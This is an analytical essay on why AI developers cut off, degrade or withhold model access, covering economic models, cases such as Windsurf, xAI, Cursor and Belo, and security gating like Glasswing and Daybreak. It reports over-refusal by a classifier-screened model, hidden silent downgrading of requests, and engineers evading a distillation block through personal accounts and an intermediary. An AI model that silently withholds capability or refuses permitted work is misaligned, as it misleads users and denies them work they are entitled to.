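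These are sensible reasons, but the formal model does not prove that lowering quality is more profitable than raising the fee. The developer chooses both quality and the fee, but Besanson holds the fee fixed when deriving the condition for discrimination. The fee is also a flat amount per rival, so the developer loses fee revenue only when a rival leaves the market. In practice, most customers pay by use. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 came from usage-based charges. A developer paid by use loses revenue whenever its rival loses a user, so it has less to gain from giving the rival poor service than the model implies.

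The assumption of a single supplier matters even more. Besanson defends it by arguing that many business customers depend on one developer even when several exist, because they have built their products around one model's features. But Besanson also notes that companies increasingly use routing software that can send the same request to different developers. These customers can credibly threaten to leave, so a developer has less incentive to degrade their service. The model uses η alone to cover rivals that close down, switch developers or move only part of their traffic. Besanson leaves competition between several developers to future work.

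Besanson also applies the model to real companies, but the resulting numbers don't follow from the formula. The paper reports a quality gap of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business, and presents these as a rough ranking of risk, not as estimates. With the inputs the paper lists for Google, including 20 rivals, no combination of market shares and service quality gives a gap above 0.05.

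Besanson gives Anthropic a low score because serving business customers poorly would put most of its income at risk for the sake of a smaller consumer business. Besanson estimates that business customers and the API bring in about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The exception is programming tools, where Claude Code is a large business and competes directly with customers. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than it gave those customers.

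Besanson proposes testing for degraded access directly by sending identical requests at the same time through a developer's own app and its API. Repeating this for months would separate lasting gaps from those caused by heavy traffic on busy days. Nobody had published systematic measurements of this kind by April 2026. Even a careful test would have trouble accounting for features that the developer adds to its own app, since some of these are ordinary product design.

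### What a developer gives up by relying on its own app

A developer that drives independent apps away has to reach users through its own product. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies when it is profitable to combine the model and app businesses. In the paper's economic model, a developer sets a licence fee and decides how much technical information to publish, and an independent company then adapts the developer's AI model for its app. Later, a competing developer enters with its own AI model.

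As the app company's staff use a model, they learn where it fails and how best to instruct it. Much of this knowledge would be of little use with another company's model, so leaving the original developer is costly even if no contract penalizes it.

If the developer and the app company merge, the fee between them disappears. The merged company puts more work into adapting the model and learns more as a result. But it is committed to its own model, so it can't switch if the newcomer's model turns out to be cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues find that when this learning is strong, the merger raises the companies' combined profit and benefits consumers. When learning is weak, the merger can leave both worse off.

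A developer that replaces its customers' apps with its own takes a similar risk. An independent programming tool can use whichever model is best that month, but the developer's own tool usually cannot. Xu and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the merged company uses only its own model, but this is not inevitable. Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, added Claude to its Copilot assistant. Besanson suggests that competitors and regulators pushed Microsoft in that direction.

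Xu and colleagues also show that a developer can profit from dependence without refusing anyone. If learning is weak, the developer does best by charging a high fee, publishing information freely and letting the customer leave later. If learning is somewhat stronger, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, which makes it harder for the customer to adapt a competitor's model. If learning is very strong, it charges a low fee at first so that the customer uses the model heavily and stays. It can then publish more again, though not everything. Restricting information is a mild form of degraded access, and in the paper's model the developer restricts most when learning is moderately strong, when customers are worth keeping but might still leave.

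### Open early, closed late

A company may also charge a low price at first to prepare for imposing worse terms later. In the 2005 testimony, Shapiro used the phrase "open early, closed late" to describe dominant firms that first welcome outside companies and later shut them out. In *Antitrust and AI*, a speech given as a member of the Federal Trade Commission, Holyoak (2025) applied the idea to AI. A developer offers generous access so that other companies build products on its model, and those products help make the developer dominant. The developer then has less reason to be generous, and it raises its fees or restricts access.

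Besanson works out how much a developer can worsen a customer's terms in the closed phase. Suppose a customer could earn $90 a month with another developer's model, but switching would cost it $30. The customer will stay as long as it earns at least $60 with its current developer. If it now earns $100, the developer can worsen its terms by up to $40 before the customer leaves. This amount rises with the cost of switching.

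But customers can make the same calculation in advance. A company that expects to lose $40 later will demand better terms now, build its product so that it can switch easily, or choose another developer. In Besanson's model, which includes this effect, some worthwhile products never get built because their makers expect such losses. The strategy therefore works best on customers who do not anticipate it, or who trust a promise that the developer later breaks.

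Holyoak said in June 2025 that AI was very clearly in its open phase. Prices suggest that it still was in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 percent in September 2026, after OpenAI had cut its prices fivefold in July, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, however, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that the complaints fit both an AI company squeezing its customers and ordinary shortages of capacity, and leaves the question for future testing.

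Shapiro suggests telling such cases apart by asking what changed. If a supplier's costs went up, or it launched a better product, worse terms may have an innocent explanation. That is less likely if the only change is that the customer became a competitor.

Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack* gives a reason to expect the closed phase in products rather than in the API. They argue that leading models are so similar, and so easy to swap, that competition will push the price of inference down towards the cost of providing it. They calculate that at a profit margin of 5 percent, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year to recover its expected investment within five years. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output.

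Developers therefore have a strong incentive to sell products that customers find hard to leave. An AI agent that works with every team in a company accumulates the company's documents, habits and unwritten knowledge, and the company may be unable to take these to another developer. A developer could raise prices or restrict access much more easily for that company than for one that only sends requests to an API.

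### Could the best models become too valuable to sell?

A developer might also stop selling its strongest model to anyone and use it only in its own products. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in July 2026, argues that the choice depends on how far ahead the developer is. A developer with a large lead can sell access at a high margin because customers have no comparable alternative. If several developers are level, access brings in little money and they have to compete on products. A developer with a narrow lead may do best to keep the model to itself and build products that competitors cannot match with older technology. Big Technology placed OpenAI and Anthropic in this last group.

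Narayanan and Kapur report a related prediction by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, that the leading developers will let their API businesses decay to protect more profitable products.

The break-even example supports only part of this argument. A narrow lead does make refusal cheaper. If competition cuts the developer's profit on the rival's users from $4 to $1, the break-even share falls from 40 to 10 percent. But a narrow lead also makes refusal less effective, because the rival can switch to a model that is almost as good. If the rival loses only 5 percent of its users, refusal still doesn't pay. Hoarding therefore makes sense only when a small advantage in the model makes a large difference to the product.

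Refusing or degrading access is more likely to pay in some businesses than in others. In financial trading, a model that spots mispriced shares slightly sooner than everyone else's can be worth a great deal, and the advantage disappears once other traders have the same model. In medicine or law, the customer contributes expertise, licences and clients that a developer would struggle to replace, so selling access to the customer may earn more than competing with it.

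Besanson's paper includes a formal version of hoarding, in which the developer offers a stronger model only to selected partners. The developer gains more when the stronger model is further ahead of the public one and when it leaves out a larger share of customers. Besanson argues that this advantage lasts as long as the developer chooses not to release the model. That is true if there is only one developer, but in reality the advantage ends when another developer releases an equally good model. Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in October 2026, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Yeni Şafak. A developer that withheld a model would have about that long to turn its lead into a product that people would keep using afterwards.

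Hoarding would also be expensive. Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and it expects usage-based charges to remain "the substantial majority" of the total, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Some of that money comes from people using Anthropic's own products, so the company would not lose all of it if it stopped selling access to others. But more than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports, and the newest models are the ones a hoarding developer would withhold.

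OpenAI would give up a smaller share of its revenue than Anthropic by restricting API access. Besanson estimates that the API brings in about a third of OpenAI's revenue and ChatGPT the rest. If commercial hoarding begins, it is more likely to start at a company with a large consumer product and a small API business than at Anthropic.

Investors can push a company either to restrict access or to keep selling it. They want the high margins that products can bring, but they also watch quarterly revenue. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but this was seen as disappointing because growth had slowed. Anthropic has also committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of its sales. A company with such commitments can't easily give up a large source of income while it waits for new products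 to succeed.

Some of Anthropic's investors would lose money directly. Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of its sales in 2025, and Reuters calculates that they kept about 16 cents of every dollar. They also supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so they could put pressure on it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly rejected the idea of keeping the best AI from the public. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview in July 2026, and he called concentrated power over AI terrifying. The statement doesn't bind OpenAI, but the company would lose some of its customers' trust if it went back on it. Big Technology itself describes hoarding as possible rather than likely. Developers have already kept strong models from the public for security and capacity reasons, and a company with a commercial motive could give the same reasons.

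### When to expect a commercial refusal

A company is most likely to refuse or degrade access for commercial reasons when most of the following are true:

- It earns far more from a user of its own product than from a user of the customer's product, and it cannot close the difference by raising its fee.
- Many of the customer's users would move to that product, instead of staying with the customer or choosing a third company.
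- The customer would need months to switch to another supplier, or would end up with a noticeably worse product.
- The customer brings in little of the supplier's revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers, by contrast, provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.
- Other customers are unlikely to leave in response, either because they do not compete with the supplier or because they cannot tell that the refusal was deliberate.

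## Which customers have AI and cloud companies cut off, and why?

Most publicly known cut-offs have been in the market for AI programming tools, where model developers supply some of their own competitors. Suppliers have also cut off customers because of their nationality or conduct, and at least once by mistake. In the six cases below, the supplier acted without a government order.

| Supplier and customer | Date | Notice | What happened next |
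|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Windsurf | June 2025 | Five days | Paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model by mid-July |
| Anthropic and Chinese-controlled companies | September 2025 | None | Majority Chinese-owned firms lost access wherever they operated |
| Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit | September 2025 | Not disclosed | The unit lost some services, and Microsoft's other work for Israel continued |
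| Anthropic and xAI | January 2026 | None reported | Some xAI engineers reportedly kept using Claude by other routes |
| Anthropic and Belo | April 2026 | None | Access returned after more than 15 hours |
| OpenAI and Cursor | August 2026 | 76 days | OpenAI postponed the cut-off, then dropped it |

### Windsurf and the buyer that never bought it

Windsurf makes a programming tool that lets users choose among models from many developers. In spring 2025, the tool's default model was a version of Claude that Windsurf had adapted. OpenAI was negotiating to buy the company for about $3 billion, and in early May the press reported a deal. According to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), less than a month after those reports, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose access to the Claude 3 models within five days.

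Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity from other companies, but not enough for all its users. According to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf's team wrote before Cognition bought the company, Windsurf removed the Claude 3 models from its free plan. Free users could keep using them only by buying access from Anthropic and connecting that account to Windsurf. Windsurf also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to help users through the shortage, but some still left for competing tools.

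Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Anthropic's spokesperson spoke of keeping capacity for "sustainable partnerships", while Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the reported sale was the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, and he also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

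Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule. Few companies would be happy to supply their main competitor, but OpenAI did not own Windsurf yet, and its deal to buy the company later collapsed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and in mid-July Cognition, which makes another programming tool, bought the rest of the company. Two days after that purchase was announced, Windsurf said that all its paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing suggests that OpenAI's interest in Windsurf had mattered more than the shortage of computing power, which is unlikely to have eased in the same week.

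Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, call Anthropic's cutoff of Windsurf a "kill switch" that a dominant supplier used against a downstream competitor. Anthropic's Claude Code did compete with Windsurf, but it was a niche tool for much of 2025, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. Anthropic therefore probably cared more about keeping Claude away from OpenAI than about winning Windsurf's users.

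Other customers had reason to worry either way. At the conference where Kaplan explained the decision, a reporter pointed out that start-ups had just seen Anthropic cut off access at will, and that any of them might one day compete with Anthropic.

### xAI: blocking a customer's customer

In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had been using Claude to benchmark its own models and test safety responses, which Anthropic treated as a breach of its terms.

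In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through Cursor, an Anthropic customer that offers models from several companies. Many xAI developers found out when Claude stopped responding. The xAI co-founder Tony Wu then told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying a new policy to all its major competitors.

VentureBeat traces the block to a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that forbids customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. Read broadly, the clause could also apply to Cursor, whose editor competes with Claude Code and which has trained its own model. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor anyway. A clause this broad lets the supplier choose which customers to enforce it against.

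Wu expected Anthropic's block to hurt productivity but also to push xAI to build its own coding models, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*. In Hirschman's theory of trade, weaker parties likewise try to end their dependence.

Later reporting supports Anthropic's suspicions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* cites a report in The Information that xAI had spent months on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. After the block, xAI engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI. If that is right, Anthropic had a good reason to act, but cutting off official access did not end the copying.

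### Cursor: a cut-off that never happened

SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says its contract let it cancel within a limited time after a change of control (a change in who owns the customer). OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor could choose an earlier date.

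OpenAI said it could not trust Cursor's new owner to respect its terms, though it did not accuse Cursor itself of anything. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added that it had a new level of responsibility for how customers used Astra, its upcoming and more powerful model.

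Musk had earlier ended OpenAI's access to Twitter's full feed of posts because he decided that the roughly $2 million a year OpenAI paid was too low, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but that only about 5 percent of its user traffic went to OpenAI's models. Truell had an interest in reassuring customers, and some of them could have relied entirely on OpenAI even if its share of total traffic was small. Cursor was still far less exposed than Windsurf had been, because Windsurf's default model was a version of Claude.

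Cursor's users also had several ways around the planned cut-off. They could use their own OpenAI key, reach the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, or switch to another developer's model or Cursor's own, Composer 2.5. The first two routes weaken OpenAI's case a little, since its models would still have produced output inside a tool that SpaceX owned. However, each user with a key would have had a direct contract with OpenAI, which could have closed that user's account for a breach.

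OpenAI said it would give Cursor no new models during the notice period, so Cursor's selection of models would have grown older while its competitors' improved.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI attributed the agreement to technical progress by both teams and stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs.

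The companies have published no details of those protections and did not disclose the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Other explanations for the reversal are therefore possible. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats some guesses from TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue from a popular tool before listing its shares, and SpaceX may want OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Nothing confirms either guess.

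If trust was the problem, better safeguards could have solved it. But the outcome also fits a pattern where a supplier threatens to leave, gets better terms and keeps the customer. The right to cancel would soon have expired, so OpenAI had a reason to give notice in August even if it hoped to make a deal later.

Anthropic reacted to the same takeover in the opposite way. After a competitor bought Cursor, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, even though Anthropic had blocked xAI eight months earlier and had cut off Windsurf because a competitor might buy it.

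One difference is that Anthropic was renting computing capacity from SpaceX by May 2026, for which Clubic reports it pays $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic has not said that this influenced its decision, and Cursor was also a valuable customer. But Anthropic would be taking a risk by refusing to supply a company from which it rents so much capacity.

### Chinese-controlled companies

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control, even those operating outside China. The rule covers any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another country where Anthropic does not sell. A software firm in Singapore would lose access to Claude if a Chinese group bought 51 percent of it, even if its work stayed the same. The restriction depends on who owns the customer, as in the Windsurf and Cursor cases.

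Anthropic already refused to sell in China, but said that Chinese groups were using its models through subsidiaries abroad. It argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to serve the Chinese military or train competing models. Its new rule barring these subsidiaries took effect immediately.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That is a small but significant share of its 2025 revenue. The rule also excludes subsidiaries that would never have done anything harmful. Anthropic defends this by saying that it cannot easily identify those subsidiaries, whereas ownership is easier to check.

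Companies that lost access to Claude could still use China's open-weight models, which are widely used and which no American company can withdraw. The best American models may have been more capable.

### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

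In this case, Microsoft acted because of what the customer was doing, not because of rivalry or ownership. It continued to sell Israel other services, including cybersecurity.

The case also shows how little a cloud company may know about its customers. Microsoft said it had not looked at the content the unit stored, because it respects its customers' privacy. Its review relied on its own business records, and it said the Guardian's reporting had provided information it could not have obtained itself.

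The cut-off may have done the unit little harm. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A customer can avoid the effects of even a justified cut-off if it has warning and another supplier.

### Belo: a mistake

In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up. Financial Express reports that Belo's staff had no warning and lost their past conversations and the connections between Claude and their other software. Anthropic told Belo that automated systems had found signs of usage policy violations, but did not name the violation. Belo had to fill in an online form to appeal.

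Anthropic restored the accounts after more than 15 hours. By then, posts on X by Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, had attracted wide attention. Molina called the suspension a false positive. Anthropic had said in its message that its staff reviewed the automated warning before acting, so human review did not prevent the error.

Belo also had access to Gemini, so its staff could keep working. Molina said the switch was not critical, but it took time and meant working without the conversation history and connected processes. A company with a second supplier can replace a model within hours, but not what it has built up with the first supplier.

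In January 2026, Anthropic's new safeguards against unauthorised programming tools automatically banned some legitimate users. The company had to reverse those bans, as it had with Belo's mistaken suspension. Molina could draw public attention to the problem, but a customer with fewer followers might have waited longer to regain access.

### Who waits when computing power runs short?

When computing power is scarce, a supplier can leave a customer short without ending its contract. Ramzanali and Rajan point to a case in the FTC staff's study of cloud partnerships, in which a hyperscaler gave a start-up lower priority for its leading chips in order to serve a partner that was a large model developer.

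The account of this case is brief and anonymous, and a cloud company may have ordinary reasons to serve its largest customer first. But a start-up in this position may see only a delay and never learn that its supplier chose to serve another customer first.

Anthropic has been more open about its priorities. Its subscriptions allow extensive use for a flat fee of up to $200 a month. Independent tools such as OpenCode used to get this rate by making their requests look like Claude Code's. One user estimated that a month of heavy use could cost more than $1,000 through the API, which charges per request.

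Anthropic blocked the practice in January 2026, saying unauthorised tools caused faults it could not diagnose. In April it cited scarcity. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that the subscriptions were not designed for such heavy use and that Anthropic was putting customers of its own products and API first, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026).

Anthropic was short of computing power. It had planned for tenfold growth and got closer to eightyfold, according to remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. But the shortage does not explain why it affected independent tools so heavily. A heavy user could pay $200 with Claude Code, or perhaps five times as much for similar use through a competing tool. Anthropic could reply that it controls how quickly Claude Code uses computing power, while an independent agent may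 run all night.

Competition reduced the effect on users. OpenCode's creator said the tool would work with OpenAI to let people use their OpenAI subscriptions in it. In May, Anthropic let subscribers use outside tools again, but with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). As the title suggests, OpenAI was already trying to win over the affected users.

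### What never reaches the news

Nearly all of these cases became public because a customer complained or a supplier announced its decision, so cases in which a customer quietly accepted worse terms are likely to be missing. Programming tools may also be overrepresented, because their users notice changes quickly and discuss them online. The known cases therefore cannot show how often suppliers cut customers off or which motive is most common.

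Ramzanali and Rajan warn that degraded service is even harder to spot. FTC staff learned of the start-up's low priority through a study that drew on companies' internal documents, which ordinary customers never see.

Anthropic itself disclosed the clearest known example of hidden degradation. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. When users asked for help with some kinds of advanced AI development, Anthropic had a weaker model answer without telling them. The only sign was a passage in a 319-page safety document, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

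Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because its terms prohibit customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, and because it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States, for example by improving their chips. It said the vast majority of programming and machine-learning work was unaffected. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that if the aim is to slow down AI that improves AI, the leading developer should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it.

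Within days, Anthropic apologised for hiding the downgrades and said it would make them visible. It kept the restriction itself.

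## Why do developers keep their strongest models from the public?

A developer may restrict a model for reasons other than hurting a rival. Criminals might misuse the model, competitors might copy it, and there may be too few chips to serve everyone who wants it. The developer may also doubt that it can control the model at all.

In the May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht argued that security worries and scarce compute would soon make access to frontier AI hard to get, and that the US government would then help decide who received it. Leicht expected each new model to go first to national security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American, and then to companies that had passed strict identity checks. Everyone else would wait a few months, and might only ever get the model inside finished products such as chatbots.

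### A head start for defenders

The misuse argument depends on timing. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, but an attacker may need only one flaw, while defenders have to write a fix and get it installed everywhere. If defenders get the model a few months early, they can fix many of the flaws before anyone else finds them.

Anthropic acted on this argument on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published a model card, a technical report on a model's abilities and risks, without selling the model.

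Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing them. A head start therefore helps only with the flaws that defenders can fix before it ends.

This restriction may end soon. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, was already close. The think tank ORF Middle East reports that it was the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish in British government tests. OpenAI sold it to the public, with filters against misuse.

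### Who got into Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

In May, ORF Middle East found no publicly announced partner from outside the United States. Germany's central bank called for European access. A Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not assume it would get future models early. The Swiss financial regulator worried instead that uncontrolled availability of such models would be a systemic risk.

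Anthropic wanted to expand the programme from about 50 organisations to 120, but the White House blocked the plan, citing national security and the supply of compute. On 2 June, after weeks of work with the government, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, roughly a thousand times as many as it had admitted to the programme.

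Partners chosen for security reasons still gain a commercial advantage. JPMorganChase could search its systems with a model that most competing banks could not use, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had it before smaller competitors. Several launch partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have also invested in Anthropic. But much of the world's software depends on these companies, so a list based only on safety would probably have included them too.

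### OpenAI's narrower gate

OpenAI already had a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, that loosens a model's filters for security workers whose identity the company has checked. On 7 May it added GPT-5.5-Cyber to the programme, at first only for defenders of critical infrastructure. Leicht took this as a sign that Anthropic's caution was not an isolated case.

But OpenAI was holding back less than Anthropic, because the public could buy nearly the same ability in ordinary GPT‑5.5, which refused more security requests. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company had trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to refuse fewer of these requests and did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT‑5.5 on every test.

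OpenAI brought these levels of access together that month in a programme called Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes the programme as more open than Anthropic's but still carefully restricted. In August, OpenAI split it into Daybreak Blue, which offers general models with looser filters, and Daybreak Red, which offers models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

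OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test using advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of them, and the general model with Blue access completed 2 percent. Daybreak is open to approved individuals as well as organisations.

OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, Astra, and slowed its release in August because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities. On 1 September it said that Astra would soon be broadly available, but that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

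### What has opened since

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing's partners. The two are the same trained model, but separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable. They pass requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and suspected distillation attempts, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the classifiers rerouted requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

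An average like that can hide a large loss for some users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 percent when refusals counted as failures. Anthropic later narrowed the biology filter to catch fewer harmless requests.

Anthropic now sells Fable's successor, Fable 5.2, in ordinary subscriptions and through its API. It still limits Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, though security teams and life scientists can apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

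Leicht was therefore right that trusted defenders would get access first and that the public would follow within months. Leicht also feared that start-ups might never get direct API access to the best models, but they did, with some subjects blocked.

Those subjects, especially biology, may stay blocked for a long time. Software companies can fix a flaw in days or weeks, but nobody can protect people from a new pathogen that quickly, so a short head start helps much less. Leicht suggested that biological risks might delay a release by only "another few weeks", which seems optimistic.

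An experiment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models helps explain the company's concern. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such a specialist produced better plans than any team with one. Graders estimated that such plans would normally take an average of 72.5 working days. Six teams are too few to prove much, and the task was beneficial, but a model that can substitute for rare expertise could also do so for an attacker.

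### Why one more user is expensive

An AI model has to compute every answer from scratch, whereas a software company can sell more copies of a finished program at almost no extra cost. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes up time on expensive chips.

In June, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. A job in which an AI agent read 3 million tokens and wrote 400,000 would cost the customer $50, with $30 for reading and $20 for writing. Anthropic presumably spends less than it charges, but a company that sells a word processor has no comparable cost for each copy.

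The cost of serving another user also depends on how busy the chips are. If some are idle, the developer pays for little more than electricity, but if all are busy, it has to turn away other work. If a subscriber's flat fee works out at $5 for the job above and an API customer would pay the full $50, serving the subscriber instead costs the developer $45 in lost revenue. Leicht calls access to frontier models a zero-sum game for this reason, which is accurate until the developer can get more chips.

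Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 followed this logic. API customers had full access from the first day. Subscribers could use the model at no extra charge for two weeks, after which Anthropic planned to charge them by usage until it had enough capacity.

However, a chip shortage explains high prices and usage limits better than it explains a closed list of customers, because a company with too little to sell can charge more. Anthropic set a high price for Mythos Preview, $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, but organisations outside Glasswing could not buy access even at that price. Security better explains why they were excluded.

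Leicht also predicted that each new frontier model would cost more than the last, even as older abilities became cheap. So far, per-token prices have fallen. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the Preview price. A whole job can still cost more, because newer models do more work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the model can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. If each of a thousand agents wrote 100,000 tokens, the output alone would cost $4,000.

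### Fear of being copied

Copying a model by training another on its answers, known as distillation, is much cheaper than discovering how to build it from scratch. This gives a developer a reason to restrict access even if every customer pays in full.

Leicht argues that distillation gives a developer less time to recover its investment. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop. If competitors need a year to match it, the developer has to earn $250 million a month above its running costs to break even in that time. If distillation cuts the lead to six months, the required amount doubles to $500 million a month. Leicht therefore expected stricter identity checks and more limited access.

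Developers may keep a model private to prevent distillation, for commercial reasons but also for safety. Anthropic warns that a distilled copy of Fable might reach the public without Fable's safeguards. The company still released Fable and relied on a classifier to prevent this, though distillers have been hard to stop before. For example, xAI's engineers reportedly kept using Claude through personal accounts.

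People disagree about whether filters are enough. Leicht reports that many employees of leading developers think better monitoring would largely solve the problem. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, suspects it would not. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert guesses that copiers mainly want the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and that developers could not hide this reasoning completely without making the model less intelligent. If Lambert is right, only closing access would fully protect a model. Lambert also complains that Anthropic has published too little about the attacks for outsiders to judge.

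### Less help for AI researchers

Fable 5's last restriction was the hidden one on advanced AI development. Anthropic's examples of such development were systems for the first large stage of training, software that spreads training over many machines, and AI chip design.

In its original form, this safeguard made Fable itself less effective, for example by altering the user's request or adjusting the model's internal workings. The other filters handed the request to a weaker model instead. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) preserved the original wording, in which Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

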